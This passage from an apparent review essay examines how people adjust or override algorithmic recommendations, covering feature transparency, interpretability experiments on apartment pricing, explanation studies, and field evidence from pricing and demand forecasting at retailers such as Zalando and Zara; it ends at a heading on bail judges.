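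People can make too little use of what someone else has learned even when they know what it is. In *Not Learning from Others* (Conlon, Mani and colleagues, 2026), pairs of people learned relevant information separately and shared it before each made a private decision. In three experiments, people responded much less to their partner's discoveries than to equally relevant information they had discovered themselves. This was true when the experimenter passed the partner's information on perfectly, and even when participants saw it with their own eyes.

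If people treat algorithms the same way, a reviewer who knows which features the algorithm used may still give those features too little weight. Feature transparency would then prevent some double-counting without persuading reviewers to trust the part of the recommendation they could not have worked out themselves. But these experiments did not involve an algorithm, and Logg and colleagues found that people sometimes give algorithmic advice more weight than human advice.

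### Experiments that give the person something extra

Reviewers can improve on an algorithm when they have information it lacks. Hemmer, Vössing and colleagues (2022) tested this with house prices in *On the Effect of Information Asymmetry in Human-AI Teams*. Participants saw a photograph of each house, which the AI system did not use, and adjusted the system's estimates. The adjusted estimates were more accurate than those of the system or of people working alone. *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration* (Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller account of this work and adds a second study, in which people and the AI differed in ability instead of information. In that study too, people and the AI did better together than either did alone.

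These results are compatible with naive advice weighting. Averaging the person's and the algorithm's estimates at a constant weight can beat both while wasting much of the person's private information, so beating both is weaker evidence of good adjustment than it seems. The house-price task may also have made adjustment easier than it often is. People could easily see what they had to contribute, because a photograph is a different kind of evidence from a table of figures. An estate agent who has heard that the roof leaks may find it much harder to tell whether the algorithm's "condition" score includes the leak.

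The best way to combine a person and an algorithm also depends on how much information they have in common. *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making* (2022) distinguishes cases where both contribute to a decision from cases where one effectively decides alone. In its simulations, when the two decision-makers shared few input features, more of the gain came from combining their judgements within each case. As the overlap grew, more of the gain came from dividing the cases between them.

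The combined decisions were more accurate than those of either decision-maker alone, but the simulations used mathematically optimal weights. Real reviewers have to choose the weights themselves, and they can only choose well if they know what information the algorithm has used. This is a problem for reviewers who have much private information but know little about the algorithm's inputs. Their gains in accuracy depend on combining the two sources within each case, and using the same weights for every case reduces those gains.

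Experienced professionals also have this difficulty. In an experiment reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023), professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays, sometimes with an AI system's predictions and sometimes with contextual information about the patient that the AI lacked. The X-ray corresponds to the public feature in the demand experiment, and the contextual information corresponds to the private one.

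The contextual information improved the radiologists' performance on average, so they could use facts that only they had. The AI's predictions did not improve their performance on average. Radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information, although both came partly from the same image. This second error is called correlation neglect.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, each case should usually go to either the radiologist or the AI alone, and rarely to a radiologist with AI assistance. Their November 2025 revision kept the main findings. Double-counting may matter less in other settings, as in Kong and colleagues' data on people answering questions with a language model.

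Because people can beat a benchmark without using all the available information, researchers have measured their use of information directly. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) compares decisions with those of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information at the time and uses all of it correctly. This standard is fairer than perfect accuracy because it doesn't penalize reviewers for errors they couldn't have detected from the information they had.

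The method can also show whether a person's decisions contain information that the AI has not used, and vice versa. An organisation could use it to find out whether its reviewers have too little private information or are failing to use what they have. These problems need different remedies, because a list of the algorithm's features can help only reviewers who have something to add.

### Whether a list of hundreds of features would help

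Limits on memory and reasoning matter little when a reviewer only needs to check whether the algorithm has used a particular fact. A reviewer who has heard that a roof leaks can search a list of 300 features for the roof without having to weigh them all, and a search box or an alphabetical index makes this easy. If reviewers' work usually depends on a few kinds of private information, the organisation could check those once and tell reviewers, for example, that the system uses data on renovations but not on leaks.

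Adjusting is difficult because an algorithm can partly account for a fact that isn't among its features. Suppose a busy road reduces an apartment's price by €20,000, and the algorithm has no feature for busy roads. It does have the postcode, the distance to the nearest bus stop and the type of windows, and 70 percent of apartments that match this one on those features are on a busy road. An algorithm that makes the best use of these features will already have subtracted 70 percent of €20,000, or €14,000.

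A reviewer who visits and finds a busy road should take off only the remaining €6,000. If the reviewer takes off €20,000 because the road isn't on the list, the price will be €14,000 too low. And if the apartment turns out to be on a quiet street, the reviewer should add €14,000, although nothing about a quiet street would normally strike a visitor as unusual. In general, when a private fact has a constant effect,

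correct adjustment = effect of the private fact × (its actual value − its expected value given the features)

In the demand experiment, the expected value was the same for every product if the two features were unrelated, as in the worked example. With hundreds of features, it may differ from case to case, and the reviewer would need to know what those features imply about the missing one. More features also generally make a private fact easier to predict, so the reviewer has less to add. The reviewer also finds it harder to judge how much the fact adds, even when they can see at once that it is not on the list of features.

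Feature transparency should therefore work best for facts that can't be inferred from the algorithm's data, such as a burst pipe last week or a contract signed this morning, and worst for facts that correlate with many recorded ones, such as whether a neighbourhood is pleasant. This prediction follows from the algebra, but the two-feature experiments did not test it.

A list of feature names can also mislead. A reviewer who finds "renovation" on the list may not know whether the field is blank for this apartment, or whether the records are five years old. If either is true, the reviewer's news of a renovation is private information even though the feature is listed. An organisation could prevent this confusion by showing the recorded value when the reviewer looks up a feature, which is much less to read than all 300 values.

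Prompting people to think about information the algorithm lacks is simpler than giving them a full list. *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* tested such prompts and found that they changed how people combined the model's output with the missing information, but did not necessarily make their predictions more accurate. Feature transparency may have later succeeded in the demand experiment partly because participants who learned that the algorithm lacked a feature had only that feature to adjust for and could form some idea of its effect.

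The designer of a system also cannot easily allow for a person's private information by choosing what to show them. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* considers a designer who selects features for a person to see without knowing what else that person knows. If the person draws the right conclusions from everything they see, the designer can choose the features as though the person had no private information, and this choice is also the best protection against the worst case. The guarantee fails if the person draws naive conclusions, because an extra fact can make their prediction worse.

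## Showing the reviewer every feature

Besides listing the features its algorithm uses, an organisation could show how much each one counts, so that reviewers could trace the whole calculation behind a recommendation. Sele and Chugunova suspect that this would overwhelm people if the system had many features.

The closest test of this idea predates the conjecture. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reported four experiments in which 3,800 people in total, nearly all of them with a model's help, estimated apartment prices.

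### One model presented in four ways

The participants were online workers in the United States, and the apartments were on the Upper West Side of New York. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment: bedrooms, bathrooms, floor area, total rooms, days on the market, maintenance fee, and the distances to the subway and to a school.

The researchers presented the model in four ways. It used either all eight facts or only bathrooms and floor area, and the screen either showed the weight on each fact or hid the weights. The published predictions of the two-feature version match this formula:

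price = 350,000 × bathrooms + 1,000 × square feet − 260,000

The eight-feature version kept these weights and added weights for the other six features. Both versions explained about 82 percent of the variation in prices. With one exception, the researchers chose test apartments for which the two versions gave the same prediction to the nearest $100,000. Differences between the groups' estimates therefore had to come from how the screen presented the model.

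Every group had feature transparency, since even the groups with hidden weights could see which features went into the model. The experiments tested the effect of also showing how the model combines them.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and learned the real price of each. For each of twelve more apartments, they then guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and estimated the price themselves. A comparison group worked without a model.

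People who saw the two-feature formula with its weights guessed the model's predictions most accurately. The average error of these guesses differed by up to $129,000 between groups. But on ordinary apartments, people who saw this simple formula followed the model no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature version with its weights hidden (p = 0.5). Every group with a model estimated the prices of ordinary apartments better than the group without one, but would have done better still by copying the model's number.

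### An apartment with three bathrooms

The twelfth apartment was invented and had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The formula gives 1,050,000 + 726,000 − 260,000 = $1,516,000, which appeared on screen rounded to $1.5 million. For the same apartment with one bathroom, the formula gives $816,000.

The apartment had no true price, but two real one-bedroom apartments of 750 square feet show how far off the model was. The one with one bathroom sold for $849,000, and the one with two sold for $649,000. A good reviewer would have cut the recommendation by several hundred thousand dollars. Sele and Chugunova's experiment had no planted error of this kind.

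People who saw the weights stayed closer to the model's $1.5 million than people who did not (p = 0.003). Those who saw the two-feature formula averaged $1.48 million, so as a group they hardly corrected the mistake. The second experiment divided all prices by ten, in case New York prices had confused people, and the result was the same with 750 new participants. The group that saw the two-feature formula averaged $146,000, against the model's $150,000.

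The test also included the apartment with two bathrooms, for which the researchers could measure accuracy. The two-feature version predicted $1.19 million and the eight-feature version $1.10 million. People who adjusted the model's prediction removed part of its error, but they would have done better to ignore it, since people who had never seen a model were more accurate. Among those with a model, the groups that saw the weights made larger errors.

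The third experiment changed the order by having its 1,000 participants estimate all twelve prices before they heard of any model and revise their estimates afterwards. They gave the model's predictions an average weight of 0.55 to 0.64, depending on the group. Showing the model's weights no longer made a detectable difference to how well people corrected its predictions for either of the apartments it overpriced.

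Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggested two reasons for the change. In the first two experiments, people gave their final estimate while their guess of the model's price was still on the screen. Those who saw the simple formula had guessed the model's high price almost exactly, and this guess may have pulled their own estimate up. Those who couldn't see the weights had guessed lower because they wrongly assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout. The other possible reason was information overload. The weights may have distracted people from the layout, whereas people who had already priced each apartment by themselves had looked at it more carefully.

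The fourth experiment, with 800 people, removed the guess and used only the two-feature version. It also added an even stranger apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet. Half of the participants saw a red message above each odd apartment saying that it had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and asking them to take this into account.

| Experiment | Participants | Set-up | Effect of visible weights on correcting the three-bathroom apartment |
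|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | People first guess the model's prediction | Smaller corrections |
| 2 | 750 | The same, with prices divided by ten | Smaller corrections |
| 3 | 1,000 | People price every apartment before seeing the model | No detectable difference |
| 4, without message | 397 | No guessing | Smaller corrections |
| 4, with message | 403 | No guessing, odd layouts flagged | No detectable difference |

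People who saw the weights still made smaller corrections when there was no guess on the screen, so the guess cannot fully explain the difference. The message led to larger corrections, and people who saw it corrected the model about equally well with and without the weights.

### Whether the cause was overload

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues use "overload" to mean that a crowded display draws people's attention away from something important on it, which they distinguish from strain on working memory. They inferred the overload from the pattern of results, because they did not track participants' eyes or ask them to think aloud.

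The four experiments don't show whether the weights distracted people or persuaded them, because either would produce the same pattern. Someone who reads that a bathroom adds $350,000 has an explanation for the high price of an apartment with three bathrooms. A warning about the layout gives that person a reason to doubt the price, and an earlier estimate of their own gives them something to compare it with.

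The number of features had no strong effect on whether people caught the model's mistakes, which is a bigger problem for the overload explanation. If the weights did harm by crowding the screen, eight of them should have done much more harm than two. But for the three-bathroom apartment, people who saw only two weights gave the average estimate closest to the model's price, and the effect in the fourth experiment also appeared with two weights.

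The evidence that eight visible weights were too many comes from the ordinary apartments. In both of the first two experiments, the group that saw all eight was the worst at guessing the model's predictions, followed the model least and made the least accurate estimates. But the differences in accuracy were small. The largest between any two groups with a model was about $16,000 in the first experiment, roughly 1 percent of the average price, and about 3 percent in the second. The researchers also singled out this group only after seeing the results.

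Even this small loss may not be due to overload. The eight-feature formula gave total rooms a negative weight to compensate for its overlap with the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. Participants may have taken the negative weight for a mistake and trusted the model less.

The experiments also provide little evidence about displays with hundreds of features. All participants saw the same eight facts about each apartment, so the researchers varied how much people learned about the model, not about the apartment. The participants were laypeople, and an estate agent might have noticed three bathrooms in a one-bedroom apartment without any message. Practice could not have helped much, because none of the practice apartments had more than two bathrooms.

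The results may overstate how well the message works. The researchers knew that the model had overpriced the apartments they wrote it for, and they never showed it above an apartment that the model had priced well. A program that flags unusual cases would sometimes flag good recommendations, and people might then adjust those too. It would also miss the many errors that have nothing to do with unusual features.

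### Charts of feature contributions

Few systems with hundreds of features use a formula simple enough to print on the screen. Designers often instead show a bar chart of Shapley values, which divide a single prediction among the features. If the features of a case are revealed one at a time, the prediction can change at each step. A feature's Shapley value is the average change when it is revealed, taken over every possible order. The values add up to the difference between this prediction and a baseline, such as the average prediction. Forty features form more than a trillion combinations, so software usually estimates the values rather than calculating them exactly.

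The three-bathroom apartment shows how hard it can be to interpret such a chart. Suppose the average apartment has 1.5 bathrooms and 950 square feet, for which the two-feature formula gives $1,215,000. In the most common version of the method, the chart would show +$525,000 for the bathrooms and −$224,000 for the floor area, which bring the prediction to $1,516,000. The long bar for bathrooms marks the place where the model went wrong. But the bar would be just as long if three bathrooms really were worth that much, so reviewers can't tell from the chart whether the number is right.

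Such charts seem to make people more confident without making them more accurate. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) had 37 people, some of them professional fraud analysts, mark cases as risky or not. Across 3,735 reviews, it compared eight ways of calculating the charts' values with showing no chart. None of the eight reliably improved accuracy, but three raised the odds of people reporting higher confidence by about 50 to 60 percent. The professionals were not detectably more accurate than the other participants.

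The accuracy estimates are rough, so a modest benefit or harm is still possible. In the study, charts that concentrated on fewer features did not seem clearer to participants or make them more confident, which is some evidence that long lists were not the main difficulty.

### Whether explanations expose wrong advice

A useful explanation should persuade people more often when the recommendation is right than when it is wrong. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) measured both. People with no experience of AI who read a written explanation switched from a wrong answer to the AI's right one 76.7 percent of the time, and from a right answer to the AI's wrong one 73.3 percent of the time. The explanations were persuasive but hardly helped these people tell good advice from bad. People with AI experience were harder to persuade. They accepted a correction 51.1 percent of the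 time with a written explanation and 53.0 percent with a bar chart.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a similar result for an AI system that draws on several kinds of data. People overrode its wrong advice 40.0 percent of the time without explanations and 37.7 percent with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the explanations raised the study's overall measure of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another.

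Both results can hold because the AI is usually right. Suppose it is right in 80 cases out of 100, and an explanation makes people accept an extra 5 percent of its recommendations, whether right or wrong. People then accept four more right recommendations and one more wrong one, so their overall score improves even though they are no better at finding mistakes. An organisation that keeps reviewers mainly to catch errors would learn little from that score. In the same experiment, dividing the advice into separate parts, which gave people more to inspect, made them less likely to override it when it was wrong.

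Explanations do not always mislead people. *Show me the evidence* (2026) tested an AI fact-checker whose explanations picked out the relevant parts of the evidence and described how they had contributed to the verdict. People who read these explanations relied on wrong verdicts no more than people who had no explanation. Earlier studies of fact-checking had found that fluent summaries could lead people to wrong conclusions. This difference may arise because people can check quoted evidence against the claim but have nothing to check in a summary. However, although the explanations did no harm here, they did not help people reject wrong verdicts either.

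Feature lists should help most when a reviewer can verify the entries. For example, a reviewer can easily check a floor area of 726 square feet against a plan, but not a weight of $1,000 per square foot. Feedback can also give people a way to check, which may be why explanations were associated with better results in Berger and colleagues' analysis only when people also learned the correct answers.

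More information on the screen can also improve decisions. In an experiment reported in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, some people saw an ordinary chart of Shapley values, while others saw the same chart with a second explanation of how the features affected the value of what the AI could add to human judgement. The AI's help reduced errors more for people who saw both explanations than for people who saw only the chart or no explanation. This suggests that the quantity of information alone does not determine how well people decide.

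Few studies have isolated the effect of the amount of information shown. *Engaging with AI* (2025) compared six ways of supporting a decision and calculated an "information load" for each. In the one with the highest load, the AI asked people questions about their reasoning, which the paper says probably overloaded them. But answering questions differs from reading a text or looking at a chart, so the load was only one of many differences between the six. In November 2026, *Overlooked and Underutilized* (2026), a paper about explaining predictions from tables of data by showing similar examples, still left the effect of an explanation's size on people's performance to future experiments. The second half of Sele and Chugunova's conjecture therefore remains largely untested for systems with many features.

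### Which complex algorithms people can predict

People can sometimes predict what an algorithm will do without seeing its features or weights. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, showed 1,250 people a social-media feed of political posts, ranked by one of 25 algorithms. Without any description of the algorithm, participants studied the ranking, practised with feedback, and then predicted which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher.

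The researchers expected people to succeed only when the idea behind an algorithm came readily to mind, when it was a single idea they could grasp as a whole, and when they applied it in much the same way as the algorithm did. Participants were right 85 percent of the time about algorithms that met all three conditions and 54 percent about the rest, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They were right 79.6 percent of the time about the hardest algorithm in the first group and 61.6 percent about the easiest in the second.

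Technical complexity mattered much less. People could predict a ranking by severe toxicity, which came from a complex machine-learning model, because they had a similar idea of what a toxic post looks like. A ranking by the number of first-person pronouns requires only counting, but people rarely thought of it, and their predictions were right at most 60 percent of the time.

These results suggest that the number of features is a poor guide to whether a reviewer can understand a system. Estate agents might predict the output of an algorithm with 300 features quite well if it estimates something they already recognise, such as how well an owner has maintained an apartment. A formula that combined three unrelated features could be harder to predict. Popowski and colleagues see no obvious number of features at which an algorithm becomes too complicated, and expect the limit to depend on expertise.

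Participants who could not find the right idea usually fell back on familiar ones. When likes, shares and similar counts had no effect on the ranking, 44 percent of participants still believed they did. Some people added more features to their theory each time a practice question proved it wrong, but they seldom worked out how the features would combine. Reviewers who have to guess how a system works may form similar theories and adjust its recommendations to correct for features that had no effect.

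The study is a limited guide to such systems. The researchers chose algorithms that clearly met or failed each condition, and many real ones fall in between. Some participants also succeeded with the wrong theory. In the test of the ranking by likes, for example, posts with more likes always had more replies, shares and views too.

Predicting an algorithm's output is also a different task from catching its mistakes, as Popowski and colleagues acknowledge. Finding an error often requires knowing how the algorithm works, and it always requires some idea of the right answer. In the apartment experiments, the people who saw the simple two-feature formula were the best at predicting the model's prices. They could have foreseen that it would price a tiny apartment with three bathrooms at about $1.5 million, yet their own estimates were, on average, nearly as high.

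## Overrides in retail, pricing and demand forecasting

Large retailers need prices, stock levels and sales forecasts for more products than their staff could consider one at a time. *Setting optimal prices during a sales event steered by humans* (Gouttes, 2024) reports that the online fashion company Zalando sets discounts for about 900,000 articles in 25 countries. Software does most of this work, and managers change some of the results. Unlike most participants in the laboratory experiments, these managers do the job for a living and often know things that are not in the software's data.

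### Keeping car parts on the shelf

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports an experiment by a retailer of replacement car parts. The retailer's software identified products that particular stores should stop carrying. The company's merchants could override it and keep a product in stock, perhaps because they knew something about the part that was not in the data.

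The experiment covered about 4,400 products. For each one, the retailer followed the software's recommendation in a randomly chosen group of roughly 15 percent of stores and the merchant's decision in the rest. Because chance determined which stores kept a product and which dropped it, the difference in profit between them measures the effect of the override.

The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 percent on average. But they increased it for products in the growth stage of their life cycle and reduced it for products whose sales had levelled off or were declining. The evidence for this pattern is stronger than the evidence for the average loss. In several of the study's robustness checks, the average loss was significant only at the 10 percent level, while the gain on growing products was always significant at the 1 percent level.

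Merchants may have had useful private information about products with growing demand. Few people need parts for a recent car model, but demand rises as the cars age. Software that relied on past sales could underestimate demand for such a part, but a merchant might know how many of the cars were on the road.

The experiment doesn't show that merchants used knowledge of this kind. Every override kept a product that the software would have removed. A merchant who knew nothing about individual parts and kept everything would gain on products with rising sales and lose on many others. If that explains the result, the retailer could get the same benefit by programming the software to keep products with rising sales.

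### Blocking managers' discounts at Zalando

Zalando's pricing system first forecasts how much of each product customers in each country will buy at each of 15 possible discounts. An optimisation program then chooses discounts of up to 70 percent to maximise profit while meeting a revenue target. Safety limits restrict the size of the discount and how far a price can move in a week.

Category managers, who each look after a small part of the range, such as men's outdoor sportswear, can then lower a price further. They track fashion trends that are hard to turn into data. However, they choose one discount for all countries, while the algorithm sets a separate discount for each.

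Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, blocked some of these overrides at random to measure their value. The managers did not know about the first experiment, so they could not change their behaviour in response.

The researchers randomised groups of similar products instead of individual ones. If a shop raises the price of only one of two similar coats, some customers will switch to the other, so comparing the two exaggerates the effect of raising both prices (Roemheld and Rao, 2024, *Interference Produces False-Positive Pricing Experiments*).

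Before blocking any overrides, Huelden and colleagues ranked them with the company's own software, which predicted the profit margin at the manager's price and at the algorithm's price. The first experiment lasted 15 days and covered 32,897 products in 12 countries. It included only overrides in the lower half of the ranking, to limit the risk to the business. The second lasted 13 days, covered about 650,000 products in eight countries and blocked overrides of every rank.

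The table shows how blocking overrides affected the products that managers had wanted to discount, so a fall in profit means the overrides had been helping.

| Overrides blocked | Change in sales | Change in profit | 95% confidence interval for profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, lower-ranked half | −65% | +237% | +178% to +295% |
| Second experiment, all | −39% | −13% | −29% to +4% |
| Second experiment, lower-ranked half | −27% | +11% | −9% to +30% |
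| Second experiment, higher-ranked half | −50% | −32% | −54% to −11% |

In the second experiment, the higher-ranked overrides clearly increased profit. The lower-ranked ones may have reduced it, but the estimate is too imprecise to be sure. A company that looked only at the average across both groups would have found no clear effect.

The 237 percent increase in the first experiment was measured against a small total profit. At the managers' prices, one half of the products made a profit and the other half made a loss, so even a modest improvement was a large percentage of the total. In the second experiment, blocking overrides with similarly low rankings raised profit by only 11 percent.

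Two weeks may also be too short for a fair test. Managers sometimes discount a product to clear excess stock. Blocking the discount can raise profit during the experiment but leave unsold clothes that need a larger discount later. The experiments may therefore make managers' discounts look worse than they would over a whole season.

The algorithm could identify good overrides of its own prices, and Huelden and colleagues believe the safety limits kept it from choosing those prices itself. It could not make a large change in one week, even when its own forecast favoured one, but a manager could. If they are right, some overrides succeeded because they got round this restriction, so their success does not prove that managers knew something the algorithm did not.

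Managers set a single discount for all countries, which probably explains some of the bad overrides. When the researchers blocked managers' changes, prices varied more between countries. A manager could be right about a trend in Germany and still choose a bad price for Italy. But the experiments did not let managers set a separate discount for each country, so the results can't show how much of the loss came from using a single one.

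### Old habits at Zara

The clothing chain Zara had similar software for its end-of-season sales, which forecast demand and searched for the prices that would bring in the most revenue. A pilot in two countries in 2008 increased clearance revenue by 5.8 percent. Zara then introduced the system more widely but left the final decision to its country managers.

Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023) found in *Believing in Analytics* that, in the winter sales of 2010, the managers accepted 61 percent of the recommended prices in countries where Zara owned the stores and 46 percent in countries with franchises. When they departed from a recommendation, they usually set a lower price. The median recommendation was to leave the price unchanged for another week, while the median decision was to cut it by 20 percent.

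Before the software arrived, managers cut a price, as a rule of thumb, if the stock seemed unlikely to sell out before the sales ended. They also tended to merge groups of products into a single price category, which left them with fewer prices to set. These habits persisted. For each extra week that a category's stock would take to sell out, managers of Zara's own stores were 0.9 percentage points more likely to change the recommended price, and their changes were about 11 percent larger on average.

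Selling all the stock does not necessarily bring in the most revenue. A shop that sells 80 of 100 shirts at €15 takes €1,200, while one that sells all 100 at €10 takes €1,000. But unsold shirts are easy to see, and the weekly reports displayed stock and sales prominently. Zara paid managers in proportion to the revenue they generated, so they had no financial reason to clear stock at the expense of revenue.

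Zara changed the screen twice to draw attention to revenue. In 2011 it added revenue as a percentage of the stock's value at full price, which had no detectable effect on how often managers accepted recommendations. In 2012 it added the manager's own figure from the same week a year earlier. Acceptance then rose by about 9.5 percentage points in franchise countries, compared with countries where Zara owned the stores.

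Acceptance rose by 15 points among the quarter of franchise managers who had accepted the fewest recommendations, and fell by 5 points among the quarter who had accepted the most. Some of this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low results to be closer to average the next time.

Zara made each change everywhere at once, so Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca do not treat the increase as firm evidence that the changes caused it. They also could not observe what would have happened if a manager had accepted a particular recommendation. The evidence that overrides cost money comes from the earlier pilot. Some overrides may still have been right, for example when a manager knew of a local trend or a special day.

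### Changes to demand forecasts

Forecasts are easier to evaluate than prices. A company's records contain the system's forecast, the planner's adjusted forecast and the actual sales, so researchers can compare the errors of the two forecasts without an experiment. The comparison is imperfect because a planner who lowers a forecast may cause the company to order too little, and the resulting low sales will make the adjustment look right.

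In *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, Fildes and Goodwin (2007) examined more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies in Britain: three manufacturers (of drugs, food and cleaning products) and a national retailer. The companies' software mostly extrapolated from each product's past sales. The planners also had information about promotions, customers, stock and the weather. They adjusted 91 percent of forecasts at the food company but only 8 percent at the retailer, which had to make over 26,000 forecasts a week.

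The table gives results from *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), an early version of the main academic paper on these companies. Errors are percentages of actual sales. "Larger" adjustments are above the median size for their direction and type of company.

| Adjustment | Mean error, before → after | Median error, before → after | Right direction, smaller adjustments | Right direction, larger adjustments |
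|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 29% → 40% | 20% → 18% | 55% | 74% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 47% → 27% | 21% → 16% | 63% | 79% |
| Retailer, upward | 32% → 65% | 21% → 43% | 36% | 61% |
| Retailer, downward | 41% → 29% | 25% → 21% | 77% | 82% |

At the manufacturers, upward and downward adjustments together reduced the mean error by 3.6 percentage points. Downward adjustments did much better than upward ones, which raised the mean error but slightly lowered the median. The increase in the mean therefore came from a minority of upward adjustments that were badly wrong.

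Percentage errors exaggerate the contrast between upward and downward adjustments, because a forecast that is too low can be off by at most 100 percent of actual sales, while one that is too high can be off by any amount. But upward adjustments were also more often in the wrong direction, which does not depend on how the size of errors is measured. Fildes and Goodwin blame optimism, encouraged by colleagues in sales and marketing.

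Larger adjustments were more likely to be in the right direction. Smaller upward adjustments at the manufacturers were in the right direction only 55 percent of the time. Planners have to explain big changes that go wrong, so most probably make them only when they have good information. However, large upward adjustments often went too far.

Later work found much the same. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) kept the finding about direction in the published version of the paper, *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Adjustments typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for only just over half of the products, though results varied between datasets.

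### Forecasts that already include the weather

Newer forecasting systems use much more than past sales. In *Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting*, Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl (2022) studied 30 million AI forecasts of daily sales in the stores of a large European grocery retailer in 2019. Planners' adjustments did not improve accuracy on average. Large increases were common and often inaccurate, while large decreases were rarer and generally more accurate.

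Planners changed about 5 percent of the forecasts, and only half of those changes improved the forecasts, according to *Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI*, a summary by KLU, the university where two of the researchers worked. Planners tended to adjust for weather and discounts, which the system had already taken into account, and so counted them twice.

This is a workplace example of the problem participants faced in Balakrishnan and colleagues' demand experiments, where feature transparency reduced errors. The grocery planners may not have known that the system used the weather, or they may have known but thought it didn't adjust enough. A list of features would help only in the first case. The records contain the planners' changes but not their beliefs about the system.

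### Short histories and special events

Overrides may help with new products because a system has few past sales to learn from, and the growth-stage car parts fit this explanation. Zalando's results show that a short sales history isn't enough for overrides to help. Fashion products generally have short histories and sparse sales, but many managers' discounts still did not increase profit. Managers may also know little about a product when there is little data on it.

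Revilla, Saenz and Seifert (2023), in *Human Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction*, found that uncertainty alone is a poor reason to adjust a forecast. In their field experiment at a retailer, human changes to machine-learning forecasts helped most when the forecast was for the distant future and uncertainty was low, and least when it was for the near future and uncertainty was high. Planners may sometimes know about distant events that have not yet affected sales, but nobody can predict much of the daily variation in an erratic product's sales.

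The case for overrides is stronger when a manager knows of an event the system has missed. KLU reports that planners' chances of improving a grocery forecast rose above 70 percent when they had information such as news of a local event or a competitor's actions. The 2006 paper by Fildes and colleagues cites laboratory experiments in which people also improved forecasts when their information about an event was reliable and random variation did not hide the event's effect.

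Even then, the manager has to judge the size of the effect, because an adjustment in the right direction still increases the error if it is more than twice as large as it should be. A manager with private information about a promotion can therefore make the forecast worse by being too optimistic about its effect.

### Different goals and the wish for control

Some adjustments look bad because the planner had a goal other than accuracy. The retailer in the British study more than doubled its average error when it raised forecasts. Fildes and Goodwin found that its planners were often estimating a level of demand that sales would rarely exceed, so that shops would not run out. If a product will probably sell 500 units, it can be sensible to stock 550, but 550 is a poor forecast of sales. The planners called these figures forecasts, and other managers could easily have misunderstood them.

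Internal politics can have a similar effect. In a 1994 study of a multinational company, which Fildes and colleagues cite, 92 percent of forecasters thought office politics influenced their forecasts. Telling them more about the algorithm would not remove that pressure.

The wish for control probably explains many of the small adjustments at the manufacturers. Fildes and Goodwin suspect that planners sometimes made tiny changes to show that they were doing their job. A consultant told the two researchers that people in review meetings changed more of the forecasts they saw early on, then grew tired and accepted the later ones. If planners had adjusted only when they had new information, the order of the forecasts would not have mattered. This is an anecdote, but it fits the laboratory evidence that people want some control over a forecast.

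People may also overreact to AI's mistakes. *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* (McKinley, Brau and colleagues, 2026) combined two laboratory experiments with about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer that replaced a traditional forecasting model with an AI system. People made larger adjustments after poor forecasts from AI than after equally poor forecasts from a traditional model. The researchers think this is because people expect more from AI and so are more disappointed when it fails. People did notice how well the system was doing, and made smaller adjustments as its forecasts improved.

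### What the field studies say about the number of features

None of these studies varied the number of features a system used, so none of them tested Sele and Chugunova's conjecture.

The closest measure of information load at Zara was the number of prices a manager had to set, although this reflects the number of decisions rather than the information behind each one. In countries where Zara owned the stores, each additional price category in a product group made managers 2.6 percentage points more likely to depart from the recommendation. In franchise countries, it made them 1.5 points less likely to do so, though the evidence for this was weaker. Some people may respond to a heavy workload by using a familiar rule, and others by accepting the software's recommendation.

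Comparing the British companies with the grocery retailer comes closer to testing the conjecture. The British software used little besides past sales, and the manufacturers' adjustments improved accuracy on average. The grocery system also used weather and discounts, and planners' adjustments did not improve accuracy on average. This fits the conjecture, but the two sets of data were more than a decade apart, and the manufacturers forecast monthly sales across the company while the grocer forecast daily sales in individual stores. The British retailer also complicates the comparison, because its software was simple but its upward adjustments made forecasts much less accurate. Repeating the previous week's sales would have been more accurate than either the software's forecasts or the planners'.

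The comparison at the retailer that switched to AI avoids some of these problems because the company stayed the same. But the switch also changed the forecasting method, its accuracy and what people expected of it, so any change in the planners' behaviour could have come from one of these rather than from the number of features.

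## Overrides by judges, child-welfare screeners and doctors

Judges, child-welfare workers and doctors often know more about a case than the algorithm that advises them. A judge may read that a defendant has threatened a witness, a hotline worker hears a caller describe a family, and a doctor knows a patient's history. Their results are mixed, although they should be among the best at overriding algorithms if private information is what makes overrides succeed. Most of the bail judges in one large study did worse than their algorithm, while hotline workers in Pennsylvania were good at resisting scores that a software fault had made too low.

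### Bail judges in one American city

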